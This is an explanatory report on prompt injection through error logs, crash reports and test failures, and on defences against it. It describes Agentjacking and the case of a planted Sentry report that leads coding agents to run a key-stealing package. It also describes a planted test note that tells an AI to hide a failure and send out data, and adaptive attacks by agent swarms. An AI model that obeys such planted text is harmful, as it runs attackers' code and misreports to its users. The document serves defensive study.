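As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals using error messages or logs for prompt injection. Agentjacking worked at real companies, but researchers carried it out. PointGuard AI describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Tenet said in August that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable to Ghostjacking, but that claim doesn't identify any victims.

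Tech Jacks Solutions warned of "active exploitation" of Agentjacking through 21 June, but noted that Tenet's figures were self-reported and that the corroboration came from a single source. The warning may refer only to Tenet's tests, which ended on 17 June according to Hackread.

The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such attacks are still rare, but victims could easily miss one. Tenet's claim that firewalls and other security tools have nothing to detect, because every action in the chain is authorized, seems too strong. Monitoring software could notice an unfamiliar package reading cloud keys and contacting an unknown server. But an investigator who found the package might well conclude that the developer had installed it by mistake. To trace it to a false error report, she would need a record of what the agent had read.

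Criminals may also have had little reason to use agentjacking, which requires a developer who uses Sentry, has connected an agent to it, lets the agent run commands and asks it to fix errors. A thief who only wants passwords can send a phishing email to anybody. But an attacker can send one false report to thousands of projects at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so the attack could be profitable even if very few of them met all the requirements.

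### How the vendors replied

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry's reply seems to be public only through Tenet's account, which Callahan summarizes. Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". According to Heal Security, Sentry was referring to the point where reports arrive, and suggested fixing the problem with software on the model's side. Sentry did add a filter that blocks a specific string from Tenet's tests, but an attacker could avoid it by using different words.

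OpenClaw's maintainers changed their program, but wrote that the flaw's impact depends on who or what reads the logs. That is true, but it is less reassuring here because OpenClaw's assistant reads its own logs when the owner asks for help.

Google paid Tenable a bounty and changed Gemini Cloud Assist, but told Shah that guardrail bypasses were outside the scope of its reward program. Google may have treated the two reports differently because Tenable had a complete attack on a Google product, while Shah had shown that one layer of protection didn't work.

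Companies were apparently more willing to make changes when they controlled the whole route. In Tenable's case, Google supplied the log, the assistant and the model, so it could not refer the problem to anyone else. In Agentjacking, Sentry supplies the error report and the MCP server, other companies supply the agent and the model, and the victim connects them. Each can point to a step that somebody else controls. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* calls this standoff "the real story".

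Fixes don't always leave a public record either. SecurityWeek reports that Tenet also found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop that could leak data, and that Anthropic fixed it without issuing a CVE, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. A company checking its software against CVE lists would not find this flaw.

### The case against each party

Tenet itself explains the flaw in different ways. In its post, it describes an architectural flaw where Sentry's intake of reports meets Sentry's MCP server, but also calls the problem "a limitation of the models themselves". In a statement that Callahan quotes, Tenet blames the way agents handle tool output.

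The developers of the program that writes the log are best placed to track who wrote what. When the bookshop's server handles a request, its code has the visitor's User-Agent as a separate value, which it could easily shorten or mark as a stranger's. Later programs have to work out from the log's format which text came from the visitor. But engineers need accurate logs, especially to investigate attacks, and a server that deleted every suspicious sentence would destroy evidence. Most web servers are also older than the assistants that now read their logs, so their developers could hardly have planned for this. OpenClaw's developers could have, because they built both the log and the assistant that reads it.

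The developers of the carrier, here Sentry's MCP server, have less of an excuse, because they built it to supply agents with data. They can't be expected to tell every false crash from a real one, or to recognize a harmful suggestion in plain English, so "technically not defensible" is partly fair. But Tenet's text also looked like Sentry's own guidance, and the developers could address that with ordinary programming, by having the server display a sender's headings as plain characters or state which fields the sender controls. A model might still follow the suggestion, but the attacker would find it harder to pass it off as Sentry's. In Sentry's defence, VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* notes that the project describes the server as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop. This helps only if the human learns, before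 the command runs, that a stranger wrote the suggestion.

Sentry's server returned text, and the coding agent ran the command. People on the agent's side choose which tools it can combine and what it may do with them. The agent's maker sets the rules for approving commands, the developer may relax them, and an employer decides which passwords are on the machine. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, the agents needed no further authorization, so somebody had presumably allowed them to run such commands without asking. The maker could answer that the developer had asked for a fix, that a coding agent has to run commands to be useful, and that Sentry's output didn't distinguish a stranger's words from Sentry's own.

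The strongest argument for holding the model's developer responsible is that a model that never obeyed strangers would protect every agent built on it, without anyone changing a log. The results for Claude Opus 5 show that developers can make these attacks succeed much less often. But a model that ignored every suggestion in an error message would be bad at debugging, and instructions alone don't seem to make a model tell good suggestions from bad ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents ran Tenet's package even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data.

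### The "confusable deputy"

A December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, bears on how far to blame the model. In it, David C warns security engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older problem that they know how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the bookshop's search box. Developers can prevent this completely because a database accepts commands and data separately. A language model doesn't, so David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally complete fix.

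The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. The bookshop's student can't change the shop's database, but the assistant can, and a line in the log might lead it to do so. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to make that check. Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If they can't accept that result, the task may not suit a language model.

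This argument is based on how the models work, and David C doesn't claim to have proved that a fix is impossible. There is an exact fix for control tokens in outside text, but nobody has found one for a plausible sentence.

If David C is right, whoever gives the model its permissions bears most of the responsibility when an attack changes systems or executes code, because they can limit the damage even when the model fails. In Agentjacking, that means the coding agent's maker and the company that uses the agent. The argument fits wrong summaries less well. A read-only assistant has no privileges to misuse, and the engineer uses her own privileges to act on its answer. To judge that answer, she needs to know that a stranger wrote the text it is based on, which she can find out only if the log's writer and carrier preserve that information.

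### A new class of attack, or indirect prompt injection

Tenet presents Agentjacking as a new class of attack. Callahan reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, agreed and classified it as a systemic weakness of MCP. SC Media calls Ghostjacking indirect prompt injection, and Infosecurity Magazine describes Agentjacking as similar to it.

Such a flaw fits several entries in the standard catalogues. OpenClaw's maintainers filed theirs under CWE-117 in MITRE's list of software weaknesses. The list also includes CWE-441, for confused deputies, and CWE-1427, for programs that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that text from the developer's instructions. OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications covers indirect prompt injection in its first entry and has a separate entry, "excessive agency", for systems with more functions, permissions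 or autonomy than they need. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, includes direct and indirect prompt injection.

These entries can all apply to one incident, but they direct attention to different people.

| Entry | What went wrong | Who would normally fix it |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-117 | A program wrote outside text into a log without cleaning it | The log writer's developers |
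| CWE-1427 | An application mixed outside text with its instructions | The application's developers |
| CWE-441 | A program used its own authority for somebody else's request | The deputy's developers |
| OWASP, excessive agency | The agent could do more than its task required | The people who configure the agent |
| MITRE ATLAS, indirect prompt injection | An attacker planted text for a model to read | Nobody in particular, since ATLAS describes attackers' methods |

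The choice of CWE entry can therefore affect who gets the blame. CWE-1427 suits a planted instruction in plain English better than CWE-117 does, because it concerns what happens when the text joins a prompt. But both entries have "improper neutralization" in their titles, which implies that proper neutralization is possible. It is possible for SQL injection, but if the NCSC's argument is correct, a developer could follow all the usual advice on neutralization and still have a vulnerable assistant.

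An attacker can often write text into an error log without logging in, and can also trigger the alert that makes an agent read it. An error log can therefore be a better place to plant a prompt injection than an ordinary web page.

None of this changes how the attack works, though. Greshake and colleagues' 2023 description of indirect prompt injection fits Agentjacking without change. The Next Web points out that the same risk applies to support tickets, documentation and GitHub issues, and it would be odd to give each its own class. Agentjacking and the OpenClaw flaw are better described as indirect prompt injection through telemetry, sometimes with log forging to make the text more convincing.

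A separate name can still be useful when a company lists what its agents read. A developer who would never let an agent with command-line access read strangers' emails might connect the same agent to an error tracker without realizing that strangers can write to it too.

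## Defences, and what each costs

The bookshop could stop an attack through its logs by removing any one of the four conditions. It could limit what strangers write, keep their words out of the assistant's context, make the assistant less likely to act on them, or limit what the assistant can do. Ordinary code can enforce limits on text and permissions exactly, but whether a model acts on a sentence is probabilistic.

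### Limits on length and format

A length limit, like the one OpenClaw's maintainers added, is one of the easiest defences to add. But a false claim about a database fits in a single sentence, and a limit short enough to exclude a sentence would also cut off legitimate values. Chrome's usual User-Agent has more than 100 characters, so a limit that allows it would also leave room for the student's request.

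Encoding special characters has even less of a downside, because a program can reverse it to recover the original text. It stops a visitor from forging a new log record, but it leaves a sentence in plain English nearly unchanged. Most of the AIOpsDoom attacks on the hotel site succeeded even though encoding had garbled the planted text.

Developers can do better by separating a fixed error code from the free text. Suppose the bookshop's price checker can report twenty kinds of failure, such as a timeout or an expired login. The application discards the publisher's own message and gives the model a sentence that the shop's developers wrote for that code. A hostile publisher can then choose which of the twenty sentences the model reads, but can't add its own text. It could still return a false code, and the assistant might waste time on a login that hadn't expired. The main drawback is that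 every failure the developers didn't foresee reaches the model as "other error", with no detail it can use.

### How AIOpsShield cleans a log line

A large application produces too many kinds of log message for its developers to assign codes by hand. Pasquini and colleagues automated much of this work in AIOpsShield, which replaces the parts of telemetry that visitors wrote and keeps what the system generated.

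One line from their demonstration social network shows how it works. When somebody tries to unfollow a user who doesn't exist, the site logs a warning that includes the name that person gave. AIOpsShield prepares for this line before the agent goes into service:

1. It runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and request generator against the site, but plants a harmless marker word instead of a false diagnosis. One request tries to unfollow a user whose name is the marker.
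2. It searches the site's logs, metrics and traces for the marker and finds the warning. The line contains the time, the type of exception, an error code and a statement that the named user is not registered.
3. It gives a language model five copies of the line, each with a different random string in place of the marker, and requests one pattern that matches them all. If the pattern doesn't match, or doesn't isolate the random string, the model has to try again.
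4. It labels the variable parts of the line. The username contained the marker, so AIOpsShield treats it as untrusted. It trusts the time, the exception type and the error code.

Later, an attacker tries to unfollow a user whose "name" is a false diagnosis, and the agent requests the log. AIOpsShield recognizes the line by its pattern, replaces the name with a label such as "username#12", and passes on the rest. The agent can still see that username#12 is not registered, along with the time and code of the error.

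A repeated name gets the same label each time, so the agent can still tell whether a hundred errors came from one name or from a hundred different names. AIOpsShield changes only the agent's copy, so engineers can read the original log.

Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, give three reasons why this defence works for operations agents: an application produces a finite set of telemetry formats, those formats are predictable enough to parse, and the agent doesn't need visitors' words to do its job. The defence works much less well for an error page from a stranger's website, because the stranger wrote all of it and can change its format at any time. It also works poorly for a false Sentry report, because the attacker fills in almost every field, and if those fields held only labels, the agent would learn little about a genuine crash.

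### Attacks and repairs with AIOpsShield

Attacks using false diagnoses succeeded in 90% of trials without AIOpsShield. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, because it removed every planted text before the agent could read it.

That result is strong evidence that the replacement works on the fields AIOpsShield covers, but weaker evidence that AIOpsShield covers every exposed field. The researchers used the same crawler and request generator to find the exposed fields and to attack them. If that software overlooked a form, the defence would not have covered it and the test would not have attacked it, though a real attacker might. The researchers reply that defenders have the advantage because they can read their own source code and add whatever the crawler missed.

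To measure how AIOpsShield affects an agent's normal work, the researchers gave the Flash agent, running on GPT-4.1, twelve tasks with real faults and no attacker. They ran each task three times with it and three times without.

| Type of task | Successful runs without AIOpsShield | Successful runs with AIOpsShield |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locate it | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
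| Analyse its cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Repair it | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| All tasks | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

The researchers conclude that AIOpsShield has no significant effect on performance, but they did too few runs to rule out a loss of about 25 percentage points. They also couldn't have detected a loss in analysing causes, the task that AIOpsDoom exploits, because the agent failed every such run anyway.

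The choice of faults also favours AIOpsShield. The tasks involved a misconfigured network port and a missing database user, neither of which depends on what a visitor types. If the bookshop's search page crashed on titles containing an apostrophe, the assistant would need to see the apostrophe, but the placeholder "search_term#7" would hide it.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge several cases that AIOpsShield can't cover. Some telemetry may have no regular structure for a pattern to match. The language model may write a pattern that fails on unusual input, so they recommend that a person check each pattern. An attacker who can plant a malicious tool, or corrupt another source that the agent reads, bypasses AIOpsShield entirely. The patterns also need upkeep. The setup produced 84, 12 and 132 of them for the three applications, and a software update that rewords a log message could make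 one useless.

### Marking text and training models to rank sources

When outside text has to reach the model, developers can try to make the model less likely to act on it, for example by putting tags around each log field and adding a warning, as Pandey and Bhujang did. This adds only a few tokens, but in their tests it left some attacks almost as effective as before. It offers no guarantee, because the model reads the tags and the warning as more text.

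An attacker can also write false statements about where text came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test of a check that trusted such statements inside tool output. One planted line defeated the check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The solution was to use ordinary code to match each result to the tool call that produced it.

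Model developers can also train a model to rank its sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. The *Model Spec* (2025), which OpenAI trains its models to follow, gives tool output no authority by default. The first edition already told models to treat instructions in tool output as information, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

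That rule works better against commands than against false diagnoses. If a log line falsely attributes the shop's errors to its current database, a model can treat the claim as information, as the rule requires, and still recommend the downgrade.

Training doesn't always stop commands either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of GPT-4o-mini, an older model with this kind of training. Existing attacks scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, where 1 means every attack worked. Newer models do much better against fixed attacks, but they learn the ranking from examples, so an attacker can look for wording the examples didn't cover.

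### Tests with attackers who adapt

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences and showed that fixed attacks can make defences look stronger than they are. Such attacks had succeeded almost 0% of the time against some of the twelve. When a language model rewrote the planted text after each failure, the success rate rose above 90% against most of the twelve. Human testers got past all of them, according to SC Media's sponsored article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*.

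The best models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models follow fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition between human testers. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker to test whether the problem was solved.

They created 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated action for the attacker to trigger. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the model to record somebody's vital signs in a health tracker. The planted text goes in the result of the last tool call. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

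Teams of AI agents search for text that works. Each agent tries a version, receives a score and the model's response, and revises the text. Agents can read one another's notes and best attempts. Each team starts with a different strategy, sometimes with examples of text that worked before.

This attacker could steer even the most robust models tested, and every model became easier to steer when the attacking agents ran on a more capable model. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash resisted poorly despite scoring high on ordinary benchmarks.

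The test gave the attacker advantages that a stranger writing in the bookshop's log wouldn't have, since the stranger never sees the assistant's answer. The researchers also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. They chose harmless target actions because they wanted to measure whether a model ignores a tool's instructions, not whether it recognizes a dangerous request. A model that records unwanted vital signs might still refuse to send out passwords. But a false repair can look harmless too, and an attacker could practise on a private copy of the same assistant.

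*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* concludes from this kind of evidence that no amount of training or filtering can guarantee that a model will refuse injected instructions, because the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. These defences can still work in some cases, and they remain useful as one layer among several.

### Detection and its side effects

A detector classifies text as suspicious or harmless, so an attacker can keep rewording an injection until it passes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* gives the example of Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another. When attackers changed only the separators around the planted text, it missed every attack. Filters also missed nearly all the planted commands in LogJack.

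False alarms add to the work. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the bookshop's ten thousand daily log lines, somebody has to check a hundred harmless lines every day or start ignoring the alarms.

An outsider may also be able to trigger a model's safety rules to use them against its owner. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Tracebit hid short texts in decoy passwords to trigger the safety rules of attacking AI agents. Over 152 runs with five models, the agents completed at least one line of attack in 91% of runs without the texts and 15% with them. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the texts and in none with them.

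Tracebit used this to defend a network, but a stranger could put similar text in the bookshop's log to try to make the assistant stop investigating. It might not work as well there, because Tracebit's agents were breaking into a system, which gives a model good reason to stop, but the bookshop's assistant would be doing legitimate work.

### Limits on what the agent can do

A company can also assume that some attacks will steer the model, and try to limit the damage they do. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of tests by NVIDIA's security team. The agents that the team could exploit usually had the same weaknesses. These agents let too many people use them, could run any code, could connect to any outside address, or could reach passwords stored in plain text.

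Removing those weaknesses would have limited the damage from Agentjacking. If the coding agent's computer could contact only approved addresses, the package could not have sent out what it found. If a separate program supplied passwords only when a task needed them, the package would have found much less. The drawback of restricting addresses is that routine work, such as installing an unfamiliar package, may have to wait until somebody approves a new address.

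Developers often write such limits as instructions without enforcing them in code. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. Even if the bookshop's file forbids changes to the payment server, planted text might persuade the assistant to make one. Giving the assistant an account without permission to change that server would prevent this.

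Some agents need to make changes, and the most common safeguard is to have them ask a person first. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that frequent requests interrupt developers and that people get used to approving without looking. An assistant that asks only before it changes something will interrupt less often. The request also has to show where the idea came from, because "Downgrade the database?" looks like expert advice even when the suggestion came from a visitor's User-Agent. Gemini CLI and Codex, which followed none of the false errors from *VATS*, flag risky commands for approval, though nobody has tested how much that contributed.

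Ordinary code can check a proposed command before a person sees it. If the bookshop's software refused to install any database version with a known security flaw, the MySQL downgrade would fail no matter how convincing the diagnosis was. A list of forbidden commands will miss some dangerous ones. Allowing only listed commands is safer, but it blocks repairs that nobody anticipated.

A second model could judge each command more flexibly, but NVIDIA's testers routinely got past such judges, for instance by presenting a malicious package as a normal installation. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model identifies details of the proposed action, such as the server and version, and fixed rules decide whether to allow it.

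Under a broader guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", as summarized by SC Media, an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The bookshop's assistant reads a log that strangers write in, so it could access the customer database or send emails, but not both. The rule limits theft and sabotage but doesn't prevent a false summary, which requires only that the assistant read the log and answer a question.

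### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but within those limits, outside text can still influence what it does next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. If the bookshop's engineer asked it to email her a summary of yesterday's errors, it would work like this:

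1. One model reads the engineer's request, but not the log, and writes a short program. The program gets the log, has it summarized and sends the summary to the engineer.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the log and writes the summary.
4. Before the email goes out, fixed rules check whether this data may go to this address.

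A planted line could make the summary false, but it could not change the address or add a step to the program. The interpreter and the rules provide the security, so neither model has to notice an attack.

In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. That is a modest loss, but many AgentDojo tasks let a model plan the steps in advance. Debugging often can't be planned this way, because the next step depends on what the engineer finds. A log entry about a full disk calls for a different response from one about an expired password. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield partly because, in their view, defences that enforce a policy or an expected course of action don't easily extend to open-ended work such as finding the cause of a fault.

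Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six such designs in 2025, and some suit logs better than CaMeL does. In a "map-reduce" design, a separate model call reads each log entry and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "timeout", "missing page" or "other". The program then counts the answers. A planted line can spoil the answer for its own entry but can't affect the others. The engineer gets reliable totals but loses any explanation that depends on reading several entries together.

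Other systems let models read more while tracking which data is untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia report that one of them, RTBAS, prevented every targeted attack on AgentDojo with only a small loss of usefulness. But RTBAS relies on models to work out which data influenced which action, and an attacker could aim planted text at those models too. Another system, FIDES, labels every message and tool result and can hide sensitive results behind variables.

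Labels have drawbacks too. A summary of a thousand log lines has to count as untrusted if a visitor wrote one of them, and a rule against acting on untrusted text would then stop most repairs. An agent can partly avoid this problem by summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately. Labels can also disappear when an agent saves its conclusions for later. A bookshop assistant could save a note that the database causes errors without recording that the claim came from a visitor. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory systems and models kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on its use. Storing the source's authority with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions that resulted.

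According to SC Media, no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL. For now, most companies therefore have to rely on narrower permissions and checks.

### A customer's note in a failed test

*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) tests how well limits around an agent hold when the model obeys planted text. Cypress tests websites by operating them as a visitor would. When a test fails, its error message quotes what the page displayed, and an agent in Mikhalev's system reads the message and writes a summary for the team.

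His example website should display only the first 40 characters of a customer's delivery note. The site failed to shorten one 407-character note, so Cypress reported the failure and quoted the whole note. The note began with a delivery instruction, and the rest told the AI assistant to leave this failure out of its summary, send the details to an outside address, use a command line, and post a link containing the run's data in the team's chat.

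Mikhalev reports that one of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 reviews of failed runs, while the other two did so in 12 and 9. The limits on the agent stopped every attempt. It held no passwords for Cypress, the chat service or the servers, could read the test results only through one controlled connection, and could post only once, through a separate program.

The separate program also writes the facts of the run. Ordinary code can take the list of failed tests directly from the results, so a model can't hide a failure by leaving it out. However, the two more resistant models copied the note into nearly every summary. If another agent read those summaries, it would receive the planted text in a fellow agent's report, much as Sentry's Seer passed a fake fix to a coding agent.

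This is one engineer's reference system, which no company uses in production. He wrote the note and the limits, and repeating the note only tests the same few limits. An attacker who studied the system might find a gap. Still, the results show that an agent can stay contained even when its model follows planted text almost every time.

### Keeping the diagnosis and dropping the outsider's words

Mikhalev decided against filtering the error messages. He argues that no filter can separate instructions from data in free text, and that one strict enough to try would remove details the agent needs. The repeated failing calls in Cursor and Codex showed that agents do need those details.

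But his own example doesn't require a filter that understands the text. The problem was that the page displayed too many characters, and ordinary code can report that without quoting any of them. The table shows one possible error message, assuming the test expected the first 40 characters of the note.

| Part of the failure | Full message for the engineer | Version for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Delivery notes in the order table | The same |
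| Rule | Display at most 40 characters | The same |
| Expected text | The first 40 characters of the note | 40 characters |
| Text on the page | The whole note | 407 characters, starting with the expected text |

A model can work out from the right-hand column that the page displayed the correct note but didn't shorten it, so it can look for the fault in the code that shortens notes. It doesn't need the customer's words, and the engineer can still read them in the full message.

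This works less well when the fault is in the text itself. Suppose the page shortened the note correctly but garbled the accents in a French customer's address. The code could report that the two texts differ at the twelfth character, but the model couldn't tell why. The developers could add a check for garbled accents, or have a separate model with no tools read both texts and choose from a fixed list of causes. A planted note might make that model choose the wrong cause, but none of the note's wording could reach the agent this way. Each check takes time to write, so a team would probably write them for common failures and leave rare ones to an engineer.
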